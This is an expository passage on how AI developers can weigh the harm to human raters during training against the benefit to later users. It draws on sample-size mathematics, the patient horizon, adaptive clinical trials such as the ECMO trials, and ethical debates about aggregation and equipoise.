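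The same idea applies to choosing which pair of responses to show a rater. For each pair, the developer estimates the information $v$ that a comparison would give and the harm $h$ of reading the pair. The developer then shows the rater the pair with the highest $v-\kappa h$, where $\kappa$ is the weight given to each unit of harm. The table illustrates this with the earlier court case about cruelty to a child, using invented numbers.

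| Pair | Information | Harm | Value with no price on harm | Value at a price of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain accounts | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Plain account and refusal | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Plain account and graphic account | 0.16 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

If harm is given no weight, the rater gets the graphic account first. At a weight of 0.02, the rater starts by comparing the plain account with the refusal, and sees the graphic account only if the pair that includes it is still worth more once the refusal has become predictable. Above 0.032, the weighted harm of reading the graphic account exceeds the value of the information, so the developer would leave it out unless its estimates changed. In all of these cases, the rater's distress does not enter the score that trains the model.

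Qin and Russo give this separation a mathematical basis, because their model has one cost function for the test and another for the period after it. One of their results suggests that counting harm as a cost may spare raters less than one would hope. When the population is very large, the costs affect how often the test should use the leading arm, but not how it should divide the remaining trials among the other arms, because the evidence against each of them has to grow at the same rate, however unpleasant that arm is to try.

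Qin and Russo limit this result to cases where the benefit of finding a better arm far outweighs the losses from the test. They say it doesn't apply when the population is small, experimenting causes relatively large losses, or the arms are nearly indistinguishable. The arms in their simulation also have separate unknown averages, so trying one gives no information about another. By contrast, a reward model trained on people's judgments of mildly violent passages from a language model may predict fairly well how they would judge a much worse one, and the developer could then avoid showing them the worse passage.

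All of this requires estimating the harm before anyone has read the output. The estimate could come from a toxicity detector or from raters' reports on similar outputs. Both would probably be least reliable for new kinds of output, which exploration methods that seek uncertainty tend to select.

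## How much weight a few raters carry against many later users

In the objective $J$, the weight $\lambda$ compares harm during training with the average shortfall for each person who later uses the final policy. The right value depends partly on how many later users there are. If $N$ people use the policy, their total shortfall is $N r_n$. A developer who counts one unit of harm during training as heavily as $w$ units afterwards would minimize

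$$N\,\mathbb{E}[r_n] + w\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t} h_t\right],$$

which amounts to setting $\lambda = w/N$. With 100 million later users and $w=1$, so that a unit of harm counts the same whoever suffers it, $\lambda$ is one hundred-millionth. That seems to leave raters with almost no protection. But even then the best test can be fairly short, because a few thousand trials may settle which of two policies is better, and further trials would harm raters with almost no benefit to users.

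### The patient horizon

Medical statisticians did this sum long before AI developers had any use for it. It goes back to two papers from 1963, by Anscombe and by Colton, on what is now called the patient horizon: everyone, inside a trial or outside it, who stands to benefit from its result. Chernoff and Petkau (1979), in *Sequential Medical Trials Involving Paired Data*, set out Anscombe's version. Out of $N$ patients, doctors first treat $n$ pairs, giving one patient in each pair treatment A and the other treatment B. Everyone else then gets the treatment that looks better. If the treatments differ by $\mu$, the expected loss is

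$$n|\mu| + (N-2n)\,|\mu|\,P(\text{wrong choice}).$$

The first term covers the $n$ patients who got the worse treatment in the trial, and the second covers the patients treated afterwards. A larger trial raises the first term and makes a wrong choice less likely.

*N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology*, a review of trial designs for children's cancers, explains why the best trial size lies between including every patient and running no trial. If every patient joins, half of them get the worse treatment and nobody is left to benefit from the result. If there is no trial and doctors guess, each patient still has an even chance of getting the worse treatment.

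Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, show that to maximize total benefit, a test of two treatments with equal groups should never include more than a third of the population. The limit comes from the hardest case, where the treatments are almost impossible to tell apart. If $m$ of the $N$ people are in the test, the chance of choosing correctly improves in proportion to $\sqrt m$, and $N-m$ people are left to benefit. The product $(N-m)\sqrt m$ is largest when $m$ is $N/3$. When the difference is clearer, the best test is smaller. With three or more treatments the limit is higher, and it disappears if results vary more under some treatments than under others.

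Marketers face the same choice. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) gives the example of a mailing list with 59,404 addresses. The sender tries two subject lines on 8,910 people each, then uses the winner for everyone else. The test uses 30% of the list, just under the limit.

Robertson and colleagues note that nobody knows the exact size of the patient horizon, but that its order of magnitude matters a great deal. Most people who will benefit from a coronary artery disease trial are outside it, so getting a reliable answer matters most. In a rare childhood cancer, a large share of all patients may be in the trial, so protecting participants matters more. A popular chatbot, with perhaps thousands of raters and hundreds of millions of users, is like the heart disease trial. A model that forty nurses test for a hospital with 300 staff is closer to the cancer trial.

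### A worked example

Suppose a developer knows that one of two policies is better by $\Delta$ on average, but not which one. Individual results vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1. The developer tries each policy $m$ times and releases the one with the better average, a method called explore-then-commit. Half of the trials use the worse policy, so the harm in the test is $m\Delta$. The chance of releasing the wrong policy is below $e^{-m\Delta^2/4}$. The developer therefore minimizes

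$$w\,m\,\Delta + N\Delta\,e^{-m\Delta^2/4}.$$

At the best $m$, one more trial of each policy adds as much weighted harm to the test as it removes afterwards:

$$w\Delta = N\Delta\cdot\frac{\Delta^2}{4}\,e^{-m\Delta^2/4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{4}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{N\Delta^2}{4w}.$$

The table gives the results for 100 million later users and a gap of 0.1.

| Weight on harm in the test ($w$) | Trials of each policy | Harm in the test | Upper bound on later harm |
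|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,970 | 497 | 40 |
| 10 | 4,050 | 405 | 400 |
| 100 | 3,130 | 313 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,210 | 221 | 40,000 |

Counting harm during the test a thousand times as heavily shortens the test by only a little more than half. The weight has so little effect because the chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially with the number of trials. Every 921 extra trials of each policy cut the bound on later harm by a factor of ten. With a tenfold weight, a trial must prevent ten times as much later harm to be worth running, so the developer should stop 921 trials per policy sooner. The weight would have to reach 250,000 before the best choice was not to test at all.

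The same weight makes much more difference when there are fewer later users. With a million later users, raising $w$ from 1 to 1,000 cuts the test from about 3,130 trials of each policy to about 370. With 100,000 later users, the same increase removes the test altogether.

The bound is loose, but the pattern also holds with the exact chance of a mistake. The best test then has about 4,000 trials of each policy at a weight of 1 and 1,450 at a weight of 1,000.

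The 40,000 units in the last row are an expected loss. They come from a chance of at most 1 in 250 that all 100 million users get the worse policy and lose 0.1 units each. The harm to people in the test, by contrast, is practically certain.

For raters, the harm of reading an output may have little to do with $\Delta$. If one trial of each policy causes harm $h$ in total, the best number of trials becomes

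$$m = \frac{4}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{N\Delta^3}{4wh}.$$

Only the product $wh$ matters, so a developer who thinks an output is a tenth as distressing as it is will run 921 too many trials of each policy, just as if the weight were ten times too low.

### When the gap is unknown

The logarithm depends on knowing the size of the gap, and developers usually don't. Feit and Berman instead assume that each option's average comes from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that individual results have standard deviation $s$. For a large population, their best test has about $\frac{s}{2\sigma}\sqrt N$ people in each group. Adding a weight to the harm in the test changes this to

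$$n \approx \frac{s}{2\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{w}}.$$

With $s=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the average gap is about 0.11, close to the one in the table. For 100 million later users, the best test now has about 50,000 trials of each policy at a weight of 1, but only about 1,600 at a weight of 1,000. The higher weight reduces the harm during the test from about 5,600 units to 180, but increases the expected harm afterwards from about 5,600 to 180,000. The weight matters far more than before because the gap might be tiny. A longer test can detect smaller gaps, so the benefit of adding trials shrinks slowly.

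Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, found that this square-root relationship holds quite generally. They let the gain to a patient inside the trial differ from the gain to a patient treated later, so their model also covers the burdens of taking part. In their formula, the best trial size is inversely proportional to the square root of the average loss from being in the trial instead of getting the best treatment, so making that loss four times as large halves the trial.

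A test that can stop early does much better than one of fixed size. Chernoff and Petkau report that the expected loss grows in proportion to $N$ when half the patients get each treatment throughout, as $\sqrt N$ with the best fixed trial size, and only as $(\log N)^2$ with the best stopping rule. A large difference between the treatments ends the trial quickly, so only the close cases take long, and in those each wrong assignment does little damage.

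Anscombe's stopping rule came within about 6% of the smallest possible loss in the cases calculated. If doctors start with no opinion about the treatments, they stop the trial once the chance that the leading treatment is really the worse one is at most half the share of patients already treated. That limit is 0.5% after 1% of the patients and 10% after 20% of them. An early decision needs stronger evidence because it affects nearly all the patients.

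In all these models, as long as the test involves a small part of the population, multiplying the harm in the test by $w$ has the same effect on the design as dividing $N$ by $w$. A weight of 1,000 with 100 million users gives the same test as a weight of 1 with 100,000 users. By the $(\log N)^2$ rule, raising the weight from 1 to 1,000 with 100 million users would cut the harm in a test that can stop early by roughly 60%, about as much as when the gap is known.

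None of these results settles what $w$ should be. Some medical designs make the choice explicit. *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2011) describes a design that chooses each dose to minimize the expected harm to the patient receiving it plus $\lambda$ times a term for a single patient who represents all those treated later. The weight $\lambda$ applies to the future patients and can be greater than one. Robertson and colleagues describe another measure, which counts the benefit to patients inside and outside the trial but adds a penalty for each patient assigned to the inferior treatment. Users of these methods still have to choose the weight or penalty themselves.

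### Different costs during and after the test

So far the weight has multiplied all harm in the test equally. In practice, some policies are much worse to try than others. The two cost functions of Qin and Russo allow for this. Arm $i$ costs $C_i$ for every person who tries it during the test and $D_i$ for every person who gets it afterwards, with $D_i$ zero for the best arm. If the test stops after $\tau$ of $N$ people and the experimenter then releases arm $J$, the expected total cost is

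$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} C_{I_t} + (N-\tau)\,D_J\right].$$

For a very large population, they work out what share $p_i$ of the test each arm should get. Call the best arm 1, and let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between it and arm $i$. With equally noisy results for every arm, the shares must satisfy two conditions:

$$\frac{\Delta_i^2}{1/p_1+1/p_i}\ \text{ is the same for every } i\neq 1, \qquad\qquad p_1=\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq 1}p_i^2\,\frac{C_i}{C_1}}.$$

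The condition on the left makes the evidence against every losing arm build up at the same rate. If it built up faster against one arm, the experimenter would be spending trials on the arm least likely to cause a mistake. Harm enters only through the condition on the right, which sets the leading arm's share. With two arms, this condition reduces to $p_1/p_2=\sqrt{C_2/C_1}$, so if the losing arm is nine times as harmful to try, the leader should get three quarters of the trials instead of half.

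With three arms, the effect on people can be small. Suppose arm B is 0.1 worse than the best arm and arm C is 0.2 worse.

| Harm from trying each arm | Best arm's share | Arm B's share | Arm C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all | 47% | 46% | 7% |
| Arm C 100 times as harmful as the others | 64% | 30% | 6% |

The test in the bottom row also takes about 13% more trials. As a result, the number of people who try arm C falls by only about 5%, even though trying it does a hundred times as much harm. More trials of the best arm make each comparison slightly more precise, but the experimenter still needs a minimum number of results from arm C to rule it out.

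A general weight $w$ drops out of these conditions because it multiplies both $C_i$ and $C_1$. In the limit it doesn't change the length of the test either, since $\ln(N/w)$ and $\ln N$ become almost equal. But real populations are far from that limit. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18 and that of 1,000 is about 7, which is why a weight of 1,000 removed more than half of the test in the example with a known gap.

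Qin and Russo's theory excludes some cases, such as small populations and costly experiments, where they say it may be better to release an inferior option quickly than to keep experimenting. A test that could leave raters with a lasting illness is a costly experiment in this sense, so the theory is least reliable where the harm to raters is most serious.

### How many people really benefit

A test helps people only until the developer replaces the policy chosen using its results, so $N$ should count the people who use that policy before then, not everyone who uses the company's products. For websites and apps, Feit and Berman set $N$ to the expected traffic for some period after the test. Stallard and colleagues use the number of patients expected before a new treatment arrives, which could happen at any time.

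One of their examples is a vaccine trial among Navajo children, with about 5,400 births a year. Twenty years of births give a horizon of 108,000 children, and in the best trial 3,162 of them get the vaccine and 1,585 get a placebo. If a better vaccine arrived after five years, the horizon would be 27,000 and the trial would be roughly half as large under the square-root rule.

AI models are used for much less time. At 400 million requests a day, a version of Cursor's Tab model that lasts two hours serves only about 33 million requests. Frequent replacement also means frequent testing. If the 100 million users in the earlier example with a known gap are divided among six successive versions, each chosen by a new test, then with a weight of 1 every test needs about 4,260 trials of each policy. The total harm in testing is about 2,550 units instead of 497, for the same number of users. The same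 raters may also take part in all six tests.

However, a developer can reuse raters' choices to train the next reward model, and may then need fewer new comparisons. Users of later models also benefit from this reuse, so the developer should count them in $N$, but it can't also credit a new round of tests with the full benefit to them.

### The separateness of persons

All of these calculations pool the welfare of everyone in the horizon. In *Sequential Models for Clinical Trials*, Chernoff (1967) remarks that his version of the model is the same as one for sampling inspection, in which a manufacturer checks some items to judge the rest. A manufacturer can reasonably judge bolts by their total value because a bolt, unlike a person, has nothing at stake in whether it is in the sample.

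In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores the fact that people are separate. One person can sensibly accept pain now for a greater benefit later, because the same person gets both. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to society as a whole, where one person may bear the pain and another get the benefit. If a rater becomes ill and users get a better chatbot, the users' benefit does not compensate the rater. Robert Nozick went further in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that people have rights that limit what others may do to them, even for a greater total good. On that view, a great deal depends on whether the rater freely agreed to the risk.

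T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) has the best-known example. A technician is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon holds that they should do so however many people are watching, because each viewer would lose only a little enjoyment and no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as the technician's.

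Rating can have the same structure. Imagine that a round of ratings on the tone of a chatbot's replies would benefit each of 100 million users by 0.001 units, or 100,000 units in total, but would leave five raters with a lasting illness, a harm of 10,000 units each. If harm to raters has a weight of 1, the benefit is twice the harm. A weight of 3 would make the weighted harm larger than the benefit, but with 400 million users the benefit would be larger again. No finite weight can represent Scanlon's view, because enough small benefits would always outweigh the harm. A developer who accepts that view needs to limit what may happen to any one rater, as some of the training methods discussed later do.

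### The case for adding up

Defenders of aggregation reply that everyone accepts such trade-offs in daily life. Alastair Norcross uses the example of speed limits in *Comparing Harms* (1997). A lower limit on motorways would save lives, yet most people think it permissible to keep the higher one, although the benefit to most drivers is convenience. If no number of small benefits could outweigh a death, keeping the higher limit would be indefensible, and so would much ordinary construction, delivery work and sport.

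Norcross also argues from a chain of comparisons. Most people would let one person die to save a large enough number from a slightly lesser harm, such as losing both legs. They would let one person lose both legs to spare a much larger number a slightly lesser harm, and so on down to headaches. If each step is right and "better than" is transitive, then some number of headaches must outweigh a death.

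Aggregation can also be defended as fair. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proposed judging a policy as if one had an equal chance of being anyone it affects. In the example of the chatbot's tone, a person would have about a 1 in 20 million chance of being one of the five raters who fall ill, which gives an expected loss of 0.0005 units against a gain of 0.001. A self-interested person who cared only about the average outcome would therefore accept the ratings. On this view, aggregation respects people as separate individuals because it gives each of them the same weight. A rule that ignored numbers would let one person's interests override those of millions of others, who also have only one life each.

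These are serious arguments, but they fit raters imperfectly. Drivers share both the convenience and the danger of a high speed limit, whereas a rater may never use the finished model. Harsanyi's equal chance is imaginary, and the people who do the work often have few other ways to earn a living. The argument from the chain is harder to answer. Scanlon considered a middle position, in which many lesser harms can together outweigh a greater one if each is serious enough to be compared with it. Many cases of paralysis could then outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. This fits many people's judgments, but it requires a cut-off somewhere along the chain, and harms just on either side of it would be almost equally bad.

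Even someone who judges by total gains and losses should object to the five raters' illnesses whenever they were cheap to prevent. If 100 million users gain twice as much as five raters lose, the developer can probably afford shorter shifts, more raters or better screening of outputs. Each would reduce the harm while keeping most of the gain, so the total would be higher.

The two views also agree in many of the cases that matter most. Raters who compare replies to suicidal users may be upset by what they read, but their work could prevent deaths. A user whose life is at risk then has the strongest complaint, so Scanlon's method of comparing individuals supports the ratings too, provided each rater is harmed far less than that user would be. The views disagree most when distressing work slightly improves the chatbot for a great many people, as in the example of its tone.

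## What adaptive trials did for their patients

In 1982, doctors at the University of Michigan began one of the first trials designed to give fewer patients the worse treatment by changing the odds of getting each treatment as results came in. The patients were newborns whose lungs could not take in enough oxygen. The usual treatment was a ventilator and drugs. The new one was extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a pump draws blood from the body, passes it through an artificial lung and returns it, so the baby's lungs can rest for a few days.

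Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) explain in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* why they didn't want to give each baby equal odds of either treatment. In earlier work without a comparison group, 28 of 40 dying babies above two kilograms had survived on ECMO. They felt they had to run a randomized trial to convince other doctors, but they were reluctant to deny half the babies a treatment that might save their lives.

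### The urn rule in Michigan

They chose the randomized play-the-winner rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn:

1. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment.
2. When a baby qualifies, the statisticians draw a ball at random, assign that treatment and put the ball back.
3. If the baby survives, they add a ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, they add a ball for the other treatment.
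4. Once they have added ten balls of one kind, the drawing stops and every later baby gets that treatment.

The trial took only babies with an estimated 80% or higher chance of dying. The first drew ECMO and lived, so the odds became two to one in favour of ECMO. The second drew conventional treatment and died, so the odds rose to three to one. The next eight all drew ECMO and lived. That brought the number of added ECMO balls to ten, so the drawing stopped, and two more babies got ECMO under the rule and lived. In all, eleven babies had ECMO and survived, and one had conventional treatment and died.

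Survival here meant leaving hospital. Three of the eleven died later, one of them after a brain haemorrhage that happened during ECMO.

The trial's design could easily leave only one baby in the comparison group. If ECMO always works and conventional treatment always fails, every baby adds an ECMO ball, whichever treatment the baby gets. The chance of conventional treatment is then 1/2 for the first baby, 1/3 for the second and 1/11 for the tenth. On average, two of the ten babies get it, and there is a 36% chance that one or none does. Bartlett and colleagues later wrote that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs, the average rises to three babies and the chance of one or none falls to 13%.

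The trial therefore gave very little evidence of how babies would have done without ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledged that its conclusion depended on the estimate that at least 80% would have died. Ware (1989) notes in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* that the report appeared alongside one from another hospital, where all 15 babies with a similar condition had survived on a modified conventional treatment. Critics also pointed out that the one baby in the comparison group had been the sickest in the trial.

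Suppose Bartlett and colleagues had instead given each treatment to six babies. If five of the six on conventional treatment had died and all those on ECMO had lived, equally good treatments would have had less than a 1% chance of producing a result that favourable to ECMO. If only two of the six had died, that chance would have been 23%, too high to be convincing. Even an equal split would therefore have given convincing evidence only if the estimated death rate on conventional treatment was about right. It would also have put five more babies on conventional treatment, and at the estimated rate about four of them would have died.

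### Why later babies went without ECMO

Ware and medical colleagues at two Harvard hospitals in Boston reviewed the evidence in 1985 and decided it didn't justify routine use of ECMO, which is invasive and can cause bleeding in the brain. But they shared the Michigan doctors' worry about equal odds, since 11 of 13 comparable babies in their hospitals had died in 1982 and 1983. They designed a trial that would randomize babies equally until four had died on one treatment, then give all later babies the other.

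The trial began in February 1986. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and all nine on ECMO lived. Randomization stopped at the fourth death. The next 20 babies all got ECMO, and 19 lived. If the ten babies on conventional treatment had done as well as those on ECMO, at least three of the four who died would probably have lived.

Donald Berry, a statistician, argued in a comment printed with Ware's article that it had been unethical to randomize these babies at all because, in his view, the Michigan results and the hospitals' past experience already showed that ECMO worked. The Harvard results partly support each side. ECMO did much better, as Berry expected. But 60% of the babies on conventional treatment survived, while the hospitals' records had suggested about 15% would, so Ware had good reason to distrust past death rates. Berry replied that the Michigan babies had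 generally been sicker, but Ware cites a comparison that found the entry criteria virtually equivalent.

Doctors in Britain were still unconvinced, and the UK's five ECMO centres agreed to offer it to newborns only within a trial. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) calls ECMO's value controversial because people interpreted the existing evidence differently. The trial enrolled 185 babies between 1993 and 1995. According to Clinica's *UK trial confirms validity of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)*, 68% of those assigned to ECMO survived, compared with 41% of those assigned to conventional care. Anthony (1996), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for term neonates with severe respiratory failure*, gives slightly different figures for what seems to be the same trial (30% and 59% died) and recommends ECMO.

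If half of the 185 babies got conventional care, about 25 more of them died than would have died at the ECMO group's rate. The Michigan trial's urn design can't fairly be blamed for all of those deaths. Macrae and Field (2016) say in *Our study 20 years on* that the poor quality of both early American trials held back wider use of ECMO, but they also mention concerns about its cost-effectiveness. The UK trial was designed to measure severe disability as well as survival, and a short trial in Michigan could not have settled the question of disability. Bennett, Johnson and colleagues (2001) followed up the children at age four and found that the benefit had lasted.

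Still, a full count of the harm in a test should include the harm in any further tests that it makes necessary. Let $h_1$ be the harm in the first test, $h_2$ the harm in a second, and $c$ the chance that the first is convincing enough to make the second unnecessary. The expected harm is

$$h_1 + (1-c)\,h_2.$$

If a second trial would cost 25 lives, saving four lives in the first is worthwhile only if doing so lowers $c$ by less than 16 percentage points. A developer faces the same tradeoff when it spares raters by collecting very little evidence about a risky kind of output. If that evidence doesn't satisfy its own safety team or a regulator, another group of raters will have to read more of those outputs.

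### When the odds shift the wrong way

Adaptive allocation can also fail the patients it is supposed to protect, because the worse treatment sometimes does better at first. In the 2023 version of their review, Robertson and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials under each rule. Each trial had 200 patients, with one treatment working for 25% of patients and the other for 35%. In the table, a large wrong-way imbalance means the worse treatment got over 20 more patients than the better one.

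| Rule | Average lead of the better treatment, in patients | Large wrong-way imbalance | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple equal randomization | 0 | 6.9% | 60 |
| Thompson sampling | 95 | 13.7% | 65 |
| Tempered Thompson sampling | 50 | 3.8% | 63 |
| Randomized play-the-winner | 14 | 1.1% | 61 |
| Everyone on the better treatment | 200 | 0% | 70 |

On average, Thompson sampling produces five more successes than equal randomization, but is twice as likely to leave a large imbalance towards the worse treatment. In about one trial in 40, at least 191 of the 200 patients get the worse treatment, which would mean roughly nine fewer successes than under equal randomization. The tempered version keeps more than half the gain and is less likely than equal randomization to leave a large imbalance towards the worse treatment.

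Thompson sampling is most likely to give many more patients the worse treatment when the two treatments are nearly the same, and the mistake then does little damage. When the better treatment has a success rate of 45%, Thompson sampling is less likely than simple equal randomization to produce a large imbalance toward the worse one. In a larger trial, with 654 patients and the original success rates, it produces 220 successes, compared with 196 under equal randomization, and the risk of such an imbalance falls to 4.2%.

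The play-the-winner rule has a surprisingly mild effect in this table, given what happened in Michigan. In the long run, it assigns treatments in inverse proportion to their failure rates. With failure rates of 65% and 75%, the better treatment gets only 54% of the patients. With rates of 10% and 90%, roughly what Bartlett and colleagues expected, it gets 90%. A rule that looks safe when treatments differ slightly can therefore leave almost no comparison group when they differ a lot.

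The statisticians Michael Proschan and Scott Evans think trials should not use these methods at all. Robertson and colleagues quote their 2020 conclusion that adaptive randomization is a noble attempt to help patients but "causes numerous problems that more than offset any potential benefits". One of the main problems is change over time. If healthier patients join later, when most people are getting the treatment that is ahead so far, that treatment will look better than it is.

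In one simulation that Robertson and colleagues describe, two treatments were equally good, but the chance of success rose by 24 percentage points over a trial of 100 patients. Almost 25% of trials using a rule designed to benefit patients found a difference that didn't exist, compared with 5% when the chance of success stayed constant. Comparing only patients who joined at about the same time can correct this, though it makes the trial less efficient. Rules that reserve a share of patients for the standard treatment are also much less vulnerable to this error.

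Proschan and Evans's objection applies to AI training, where prompts and raters change from week to week. But a developer can give two models the same prompts on the same day, which is rarely possible with patients and treatments. The objection is therefore a good reason to compare outputs from the same period, but it does little to justify giving up adaptive selection.

### Equipoise and the lottery between treatments

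The ethical dispute is about what doctors may do once one treatment has begun to look better. In the 1970s, the lawyer Charles Fried argued that a doctor may randomize patients only while personally undecided between the treatments. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman replied in 1987 that this was too strict, because almost any early result would tip the doctor's opinion and the trial would have to stop before there was enough evidence to persuade anyone else. He proposed that doctors may randomize as long as experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better, a condition he called clinical equipoise.

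Critics of adaptive trials say that changing the odds of assignment breaks equipoise. If the statisticians have moved the odds to three to one, they seem to have decided which treatment is better, yet they still give some patients the other one.

London (2017), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, answers that the odds don't have to represent anyone's opinion. If some competent doctors would put a baby on ECMO and others would use a ventilator, London argues, either treatment is acceptable, and so is choosing between them by lottery, whatever the odds. As evidence accumulates, some experts change their minds sooner than others. London suggests that the odds in an adaptive trial should represent the shares of fully informed experts who would still choose each treatment. A treatment has to be dropped when no responsible group of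 experts would still recommend it, though London admits that it is hard to say when that happens.

This is a good answer to the charge that unequal odds are wrong in themselves. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, also finds it persuasive, but says it doesn't obviously give a reason to change the odds. London's reason for changing them is that patients then have a better chance of getting the treatment experts eventually recognize as best, so it is rational for them to prefer such a trial.

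Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman, who study research ethics, argued against adaptive allocation in 2015. Hey restates part of the case in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* (2019). While equipoise holds, nobody knows which treatment is better, so a patient gains nothing from better odds of getting the treatment currently favoured. The benefit to future patients has to justify the risks to people in a trial. Hey therefore thinks nobody should advertise adaptive trials as better for the people who join.

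The weakness in this argument is that experts can disagree even when the evidence clearly favors one treatment. Starting from equal chances for each possibility, Ware calculated that after the first 19 Harvard babies there was a 1% chance that ECMO was worse, a 10% chance that it was the same and an 89% chance that it was better. Many experts still doubted ECMO, so clinical equipoise arguably held, but any parent who saw those figures would have wanted it. Hey makes a stronger case about early leads, which are often misleading, and about trials with small differences between treatments.

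### Does adaptive allocation serve each patient?

Supporters of adaptive trials often say that these trials favour individual ethics (doing what is best for each patient at the time of treatment) over collective ethics (producing the most benefit in total). Sim argues that adaptive allocation fails by the standard of individual ethics, because giving most patients the better treatment does not help a patient who gets the one that looks worse. Sim cites the statistician Richard Royall, who said that a doctor with enough evidence to lower the odds of assigning a treatment should make sure the next patient doesn't get it.

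Ware's design comes closer to Royall's demand, since it went straight from equal odds to giving everyone ECMO. Ware counted this as an advantage over schemes with very unequal odds, in which a baby occasionally still gets the treatment that looks worse. But in Ware's design the odds stayed equal until there had been four deaths. A rule that shifted the odds sooner might have spared one or two of those babies. A partial response seems reasonable when early evidence matters but doesn't yet justify stopping.

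Sim also warns that an adaptive trial may need more patients to be equally convincing, so more patients could get the worse treatment even if they make up a smaller share of the trial. Needing more patients is not usually enough to cause this by itself. When results are equally variable under both treatments, the precision of a comparison depends on $1/n_A+1/n_B$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of patients on each treatment. Two groups of 100 are therefore as precise as groups of 75 and 150, since both give 0.02. The unequal trial needs 25 more patients, but 25 fewer people get the worse treatment if the larger group is on the better one. If the larger group is on the worse treatment, 50 more people get it. Sim's warning is therefore most serious for rules such as untempered Thompson sampling, which fairly often favour the wrong treatment in small trials.

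In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, Berry (2025) defends adaptive trials without relying on individual ethics. Berry holds that treating patients in a trial effectively matters as much as treating later patients effectively, and that a trial should aim to do both. Berry calls the Belmont Report outdated because it separates research from treatment. Suppose two treatments could each have any success rate between 0 and 1, all equally likely. Equal randomization then succeeds with half of the patients on average. The best adaptive rule succeeds with 65% of 100 patients, close to the 67% that doctors could achieve if they knew the better treatment from the start.

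Berry counts every patient equally, which corresponds to a weight of 1 on harm during the test. The best design then depends on how common the disease is. Berry says a conventional trial with hundreds or thousands of patients may be about right for coronary artery disease, which kills some 380,000 Americans a year. Berry considers randomization unethical for Tay–Sachs disease, which affects fewer than 50 American newborns a year.

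In conventional trials, the treating doctors avoid the dilemma by not looking at the results as they come in. Berry objects to this too, and calls it unethical to blind oneself to information for that reason. The usual reply is that an independent committee reviews the results for the doctors and can stop the trial. This answers much of the objection if the committee acts on strong trends, but less if it waits for a fixed statistical threshold. In the Harvard trial, the comparison of the first 19 babies just missed the usual 5% threshold, at 5.4%, although ECMO was by then very likely to be better.

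Expert opinion is also divided. *Clinical trialist perspectives on the ethics of adaptive clinical trials* (Legocki, Meurer and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 53 people involved in planning trials. Most of the clinicians, consulting statisticians, officials and patient advocates thought that adaptive trials definitely or probably had ethical advantages for patients. The academic statisticians were more doubtful, but there were only five of them. About ten of the 53 respondents worked on the project that ran the survey.

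### Early and late entrants

In an adaptive trial, later patients have better prospects than earlier ones. If ECMO always works and conventional treatment never does, the first baby in the Michigan trial has a 50% chance of getting ECMO and the tenth has a 91% chance. Sim considers this difference hard to justify, because the patients are otherwise equal and the investigators have chosen a design that treats them differently. A patient who could wait might also join late on purpose, which the sickest patients can't do.

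Christopher Palmer, a statistician whom Sim cites, replied that treating tomorrow's patients better than today's is what medical progress is about. Sim answers that nobody decides when people fall ill, whereas investigators decide how a trial shares out its benefits. That is true, but equal randomization would remove the difference only by giving later patients worse odds, since the first baby would still have a 50% chance of getting the better treatment. If nobody is worse off than under equal odds and some people are better off, the inequality is a weak objection. It becomes stronger if the trial has to be longer, or if the people who join early have the least choice.

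Training a model produces a similar pattern, because the first raters read outputs from a model that has had little training, and those are often worse. Suppose the share of harmful outputs falls from 4% to 3%, 2% and 1% over four equally long stages. If a different team works on each stage, people in the first team read four times as many harmful outputs as people in the last. If the developer instead gives everyone the same amount of work in every stage, 2.5% of the outputs each person reads are harmful. The total harm is the same, but it is spread evenly. Trials can rarely spread harm this way, because a dying baby needs treatment immediately, whatever stage the trial has reached.

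### Raters as healthy volunteers

Most of these arguments assume that the person in the trial is ill. Equipoise protects patients by ensuring that the trial is no worse for them than ordinary care. A rater isn't seeking treatment, so the relevant comparison is with not reading the output at all. If two responses describe a murder in detail, honest disagreement among experts about which is better doesn't protect the rater who has to read both.

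A better comparison is with a healthy volunteer in a first-in-human drug trial. Volunteers usually take part for money and don't expect medical benefit, so Hey's point about risk applies to them in full. Only the value of the research to other people can justify what they go through. Changing their odds of getting one dose rather than another wouldn't make the trial good for their health, since a healthy person is better off without the drug.

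Ethicists have therefore asked how much risk such volunteers may face, however valuable the research. David Resnik, in *Limits on Risks for Healthy Volunteers in Biomedical Research* (2012), proposed that no study should expose them to more than a 1% chance of serious harm, such as death, permanent disability or severe illness. American research regulations set no such limit. The main argument against a limit is that adults may take dangerous jobs, such as deep-sea fishing, so it seems inconsistent to stop them from taking the same risk for science. Resnik replied that volunteers often don't fully understand the risks, and that a disaster also damages public trust in research.

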